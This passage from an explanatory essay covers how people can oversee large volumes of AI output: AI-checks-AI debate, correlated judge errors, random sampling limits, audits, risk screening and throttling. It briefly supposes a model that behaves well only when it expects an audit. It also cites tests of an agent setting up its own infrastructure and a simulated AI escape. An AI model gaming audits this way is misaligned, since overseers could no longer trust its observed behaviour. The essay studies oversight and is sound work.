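| Finding the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a fault deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated escape | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap in ability widens. A chain of steps fails if any step fails, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all work only 51% of the time. Debate did best because stronger models were better judges but not more successful debaters. These estimates come from simplified games with models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to any real system. The differences between the games matter more, since they suggest that the choice of task can affect oversight as much as the gap in ability does.

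### Where the answers are known

Nearly all of these experiments used tasks with known answers, such as mathematics, code with tests, or factual questions. The methods can run without an answer key, and Kenton and colleagues trained their model with debate without using one. But they needed an answer key to see that the judge was getting worse in the version without a critic. Someone training a model to write research plans would have no answer key with which to detect such a decline. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic beats the judge, but this also requires known answers. They describe the test's usefulness for less clear-cut work as a hypothesis.

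There is little practical experience with such methods. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### False confidence or the only way to keep up?

Catalini and colleagues argue that having AI check AI creates false confidence. In the earlier example, the five-year sales forecast was too expensive to check, so the company knew it was relying on unchecked work. Suppose an AI now checks each forecast for $1. The company's records will show that every forecast has passed a check. If the checker has the same blind spots as the forecaster, the forecasts are no better than before, but managers will trust them more.

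Ma adds that better checkers won't remove the incentive to submit bad work. Paper mills only need to make papers good enough to pass whatever check exists, and one improved generator can produce thousands of papers, each of which must be checked separately. The need for separate checks is a weaker objection than it seems, because spam filters also examine every message and still handle the volume.

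The case for AI checking is that human checking can't grow as fast as AI output, a point Catalini and colleagues accept, so for much of that output the realistic alternative to an AI check is no check at all. Kenton and colleagues think debate has a better chance of keeping up than other remedies, because the critic improves along with the system it criticizes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors the judges share, and giving their agreement less weight accordingly. On this view, a varied set of checkers that people regularly audit is the only approach that can scale.

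Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the errors that all checkers miss become rarer as models improve, which can be measured. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the small models were wrong 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.20, so by the formula above, two of them would both be wrong roughly 16% of the time. GPT, Claude and Grok were wrong 8% of the time with a correlation of 0.56, which gives about 5%. Shared errors fell by 70%, almost as much as individual errors, even though the correlation nearly tripled. That is better than Catalini and colleagues' warning suggests. But a second leading model would still catch only about 40% of the first one's errors, so agreement between the two is much weaker evidence than it seems.

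Those judges were choosing between short answers to questions that had an answer key. To find out whether AI can also check research plans or large pieces of software, experts would have to examine work that a whole set of AI checkers had approved, and repeat this with each new generation of models. The supporters of AI checking are right if the experts find fewer and fewer serious errors, and Catalini and colleagues are right if the experts find just as many while the checkers' test scores keep rising.

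## How should scarce human checking be spent?

However good AI checkers become, people still have to choose which outputs to examine themselves. They can pick at random, punish producers whose bad work they catch, start with whatever looks riskiest, or limit production to what they can check.

### What can a random sample show?

Suppose 1% of an AI system's outputs are faulty. The chance that 300 randomly chosen outputs are all sound is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds no faults in 300 random outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%.

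The same reasoning works for any small fault rate p. The chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when p × n is about 3, so a clean sample of n items shows with about 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who boasted of no deaths. After 60 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim only that the death rate is below 5%. Drug safety staff use the rule for side effects that no trial has observed, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

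| Fault rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 500,000 hours |

The number of checks needed to put an upper limit on the fault rate doesn't depend on how much output there is. If a random sample of 300 outputs contains no faults, the limit is about 1%, whether the sample came from 10,000 outputs or ten million. This makes sampling especially useful when there is too much output to check in full. But a 1% fault rate in ten million outputs would still mean 100,000 faulty ones.

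The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when they report that a treatment had none. If reviewers catch only half of the faults in what they check, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Testers can also fool themselves by looking at the results after every check and stopping as soon as the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the chance that the next output will fail in a new way, and this limit stays valid no matter when the tester stops. The paper focuses on new kinds of failure because developers can often fix the ones they know about. The idea goes back to a method from 1953. If eight kinds of failure have each turned up exactly once in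 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will bring a new kind is roughly eight in 1,000.

Sampling is impractical for very rare failures. The three million checks in the table would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, found the same problem with self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

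Even three million clean checks would put an upper bound only on how often failures happen, not on how much harm each one does. If one output in a million causes a failure that costs $10 billion, failures add an average of $10,000 to the cost of each output.

A clean record also supports weaker claims when an AI agent can keep trying. Developers test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, by having it try each step separately before release. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four steps. They ask how many attempts it could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the answer is at least 169. If it keeps its progress, the answer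 is only ten, because its successes no longer have to come in a row. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test can't confirm.

### Audits with penalties

A random check can also change what people send, if those who get caught pay for it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

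Suppose a consulting firm saves $50 on each report by sending its client AI-written text that nobody has read. If the client audits only one report in 50 and spots the problem 80% of the time, the firm has a 1.6% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $3,125 for the practice to lose money on average. If the client audits one in 100, the penalty has to double.

arXiv introduced a penalty of this kind in 2026. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. A section chair has to confirm each case and the author can appeal, The Next Web reports. The high standard of proof protects honest authors, but it also means that an invented reference is much easier to punish than an invented experiment.

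Enforcement takes time too. A critic in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* expects judging cases and answering appeals to be onerous. The Next Web cites a study that found fabricated references in one paper in 277 in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. If that rate held for the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026, about 146 of them would break the rule. If arXiv pursued only a tenth of those 146, the penalty would have to be ten times as severe to deter the same people.

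The penalty also has to matter to the person who receives it. A year's suspension from arXiv would hurt a physicist whose colleagues look for new papers there, but it would hardly bother a paper mill that can invent another author, just as a ban hardly bothered the people who sent slop to curl. Companies are easier to deter because they have names, assets and customers, and can compare a likely fine with what they save by skipping checks. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so for a start-up worth $1 million, a $10 million fine is no worse than a $1 million fine.

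It is unclear what a penalty would mean for an AI model, which has no money or career to lose. When an audit catches a fault, developers can give the model a lower score in training, which changes the model so that similar behaviour is less likely, whether or not it had predicted the audit. Deterrence would require a model that predicts audits and adjusts its behaviour to avoid their consequences, and such a model might behave well only when an audit seemed likely. Auditing a model is more clearly useful for finding faults that its developer can then fix.

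### Checking the riskiest outputs first

People who check outputs at random spend most of their time on harmless ones. An organization can instead choose what to check by estimating how much harm each output would do on average if nobody checked it.

| Output | Chance of a serious fault | Harm | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | 5% | $10 | $0.50 |
| Customer refund | 2% | $500 | $10 |
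| Deletion of a database | 0.1% | $1 million | $1,000 |

A reviewer should check the AI system's deletions first, even though the system is most reliable at them. A reviewer who considered only uncertainty would start with the meeting summaries.

The hard part is estimating the chance of a fault without doing the full check. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, studies how much a quick, unreliable screen can help. The screen scores K items, and experts then examine the B most promising ones in depth. If a share p of all items is worth examining, the share of deep checks that find something is at most:

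p + 0.59 × √(J × K ÷ B)

J measures, in bits, how much the screen's score reveals about whether an item is worth examining. It is zero if the scores are random.

Even a poor screen can help experts examine many more faulty outputs in the same number of checks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and experts have time for 100 deep checks. If they choose at random, they will examine about ten faulty outputs. A screen with a J of 0.01 bits, about 2% of what a perfect screen would reveal, could raise this to as many as 29. If the screen covered 4,000 outputs with the same share of faults, the maximum would rise to 47, still with 100 checks.

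How close a real screen gets to the ceiling depends on its highest scores, since experts never look at the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top few of 10,000 items look only slightly more promising than the top few of 100, so in You's model, screening 10,000 items per deep check instead of 100 increases the screen's benefit by only about half. If a few items score far above the others, the same change could triple the benefit. As a practical test, You suggests doubling the number of items screened to see whether the best few improve.

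The model assumes that items are independent, that a deep check always reveals whether an item was worth examining, and that nobody tries to fool the screen.

### When producers learn what the screen looks for

People adjust what they submit to suit a simple measure, as patent applicants have done. Naito recounts that the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for applications with many claims in 2008, and that applicants then filed fewer claims that covered just as much. Where offices charge for claims but barely for length, descriptions have been getting longer for two decades. People once had to rewrite documents themselves to suit such rules, but a language model can now shorten a document to fit almost any limit.

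Suppose a screen treats reports without references as risky. Once producers learn this, they add references to everything, J falls to zero, and the experts do no better than picking at random. If careless producers add more references than careful ones, the experts do worse than random, because the faulty reports now look safest. An AI model trained on the screen's scores can also learn to add references.

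Naito proposes scoring several features together, so that an applicant who reduces one has to increase another, but expects AI to find ways around this eventually. A more durable safeguard is to keep some checks random, because producers can't prepare for a random check by changing how their work looks. Random checks also test the screen. If they find as many faults per hour as the screened checks, the screen no longer works.

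### Producing no more than people can check

Better selection still leaves most of the output unread, so some institutions have tried to reduce the amount that arrives. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Submissions in September were almost double those of two years earlier and led to nearly 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

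The limit may not reduce the total much. It allows 16 papers in eight months, and Nee and colleagues found only 289 author names in mathematics with ten or more in the first eight months of 2026. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. The limit also doesn't stop people from writing longer papers.

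Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, not on how much science people do. Researchers with good AI tools may produce more than two sound papers a month, and even rejected papers count towards the limit. But without a limit, the same moderators would have to spend less time on each paper or let authors wait longer. Naito argues that a limit at least makes the shortage visible. It can't remove the shortage, though. If submissions grow by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, an institution that can just keep up at first will be able to properly check only 7% of submissions after ten years.

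Another option is to require something from the sender for each extra submission. Submission fees require money, proof-of-work postage requires computing, and Naito considers requiring people to wait in person at an office. Waiting would discourage someone with a thousand worthless applications. But a person who values their time at $30 an hour would still gain by waiting 300 hours to submit one application worth $10,000. Naito only means to show that such a system is possible, and doesn't recommend it, because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away.

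A company that runs its own AI agents has the simpler option of pausing them whenever more work is waiting than its reviewers can clear in a day.

An organization can also let most output through and hold only the actions it couldn't undo. arXiv's moderators look at papers before it announces them, partly because an announced paper becomes part of the permanent record. In 2025 arXiv adopted a stricter hold for computer science surveys, which must now pass peer review first. For AI agents, the obvious actions to hold are large deletions like those Anthropic's automatic check stopped. A company can hold fewer actions if it makes more of them reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. But some irreversible actions look routine, such as sending an email that contains a customer's password.

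### Who pays for the mistakes?

All of this slows production, and a company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't, especially if other people bear much of the harm from its rival's unchecked work.

Suppose a check costs $5 and prevents a 1% chance of $2,000 in harm to a customer, or $20 on average. If customers bear the harm and can't tell which companies check, a careless company can charge $5 less and win their business. If companies have to compensate customers in full, the careless company saves $5 on checking but pays an average of $20 in compensation, so it would save $15 by checking. That is why Catalini and colleagues favour liability rules that make whoever deploys an AI system pay for the harm it does. They also expect some companies to specialize in guaranteeing the results of AI work, which would give those companies a reason to check it.

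Liability works best when victims can tell what harmed them and the company can pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $1 million runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 billion in damage. The average harm is $1 million, but the company's own average loss is only $1,000, so it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would want to inspect the system. But the insurer would struggle to price a failure that nobody has seen, for the same reasons that sampling reveals little about rare disasters.

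Competition can also undermine limits on submissions, because patent applicants can file in countries without them. A shared rule would prevent this, but even a single authority can struggle to impose a limit. In 2007 the US Patent Office adopted a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

### Dividing 240 checks

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 10,000 outputs a day, and five people spend eight hours each checking them. At ten minutes per check, they can do 240 checks, or 2.4% of the output. If 60 of the outputs are irreversible actions, the company might divide the checks like this:

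| Use | Checks a day |
|---|---|
| Every irreversible action, before it takes effect | 60 |
| A second review of the 20 most dangerous ones | 20 |
| Outputs that an automatic screen ranks as riskiest | 80 |
| A random sample of everything else | 60 |
| Planted errors, to test the reviewers | 20 |

Suppose the reviewers catch 16 of the 20 planted errors, or 80%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, one review will stop 80% of the bad irreversible actions, and two reviews will stop 96% if the reviewers' misses are independent. If 16 of the 80 outputs that the screen selects are faulty, the reviewers will catch about 13 of them.

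The company draws the random sample from the 9,860 outputs that nobody would otherwise read. The next table shows what it can conclude with 95% confidence if the reviewers find no faults in the sample, allowing for the 20% of faults they miss.

| Length of clean record | Random checks | Fault rate is below | Faulty outputs a day could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 60 | 6.3% | 616 |
| One week (five days) | 300 | 1.3% | 123 |
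| Four weeks | 1,200 | 0.3% | 31 |

If the reviewers instead found three faults in a week, the best estimate of the fault rate would be 1.25%, and it could be as high as 3.2%. These figures also hold only if the fault rate stays the same, so the company should start counting again when it changes the model.

The right division depends on how many irreversible actions the agents take. If they took 400 a day, all 240 checks would not be enough, and the company would have to slow the agents down, make more of their actions reversible or hire more reviewers. If they took none, the company could use those 80 checks to more than double the random sample.

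However the company divided its 240 daily checks, it could not rule out a one-in-a-million failure by sampling. Even if every check were random and the reviewers never missed a fault, the three million checks needed would take 12,500 days. At 10,000 outputs a day, such a failure would happen about once every 100 days, or about 125 times before the sample was complete.
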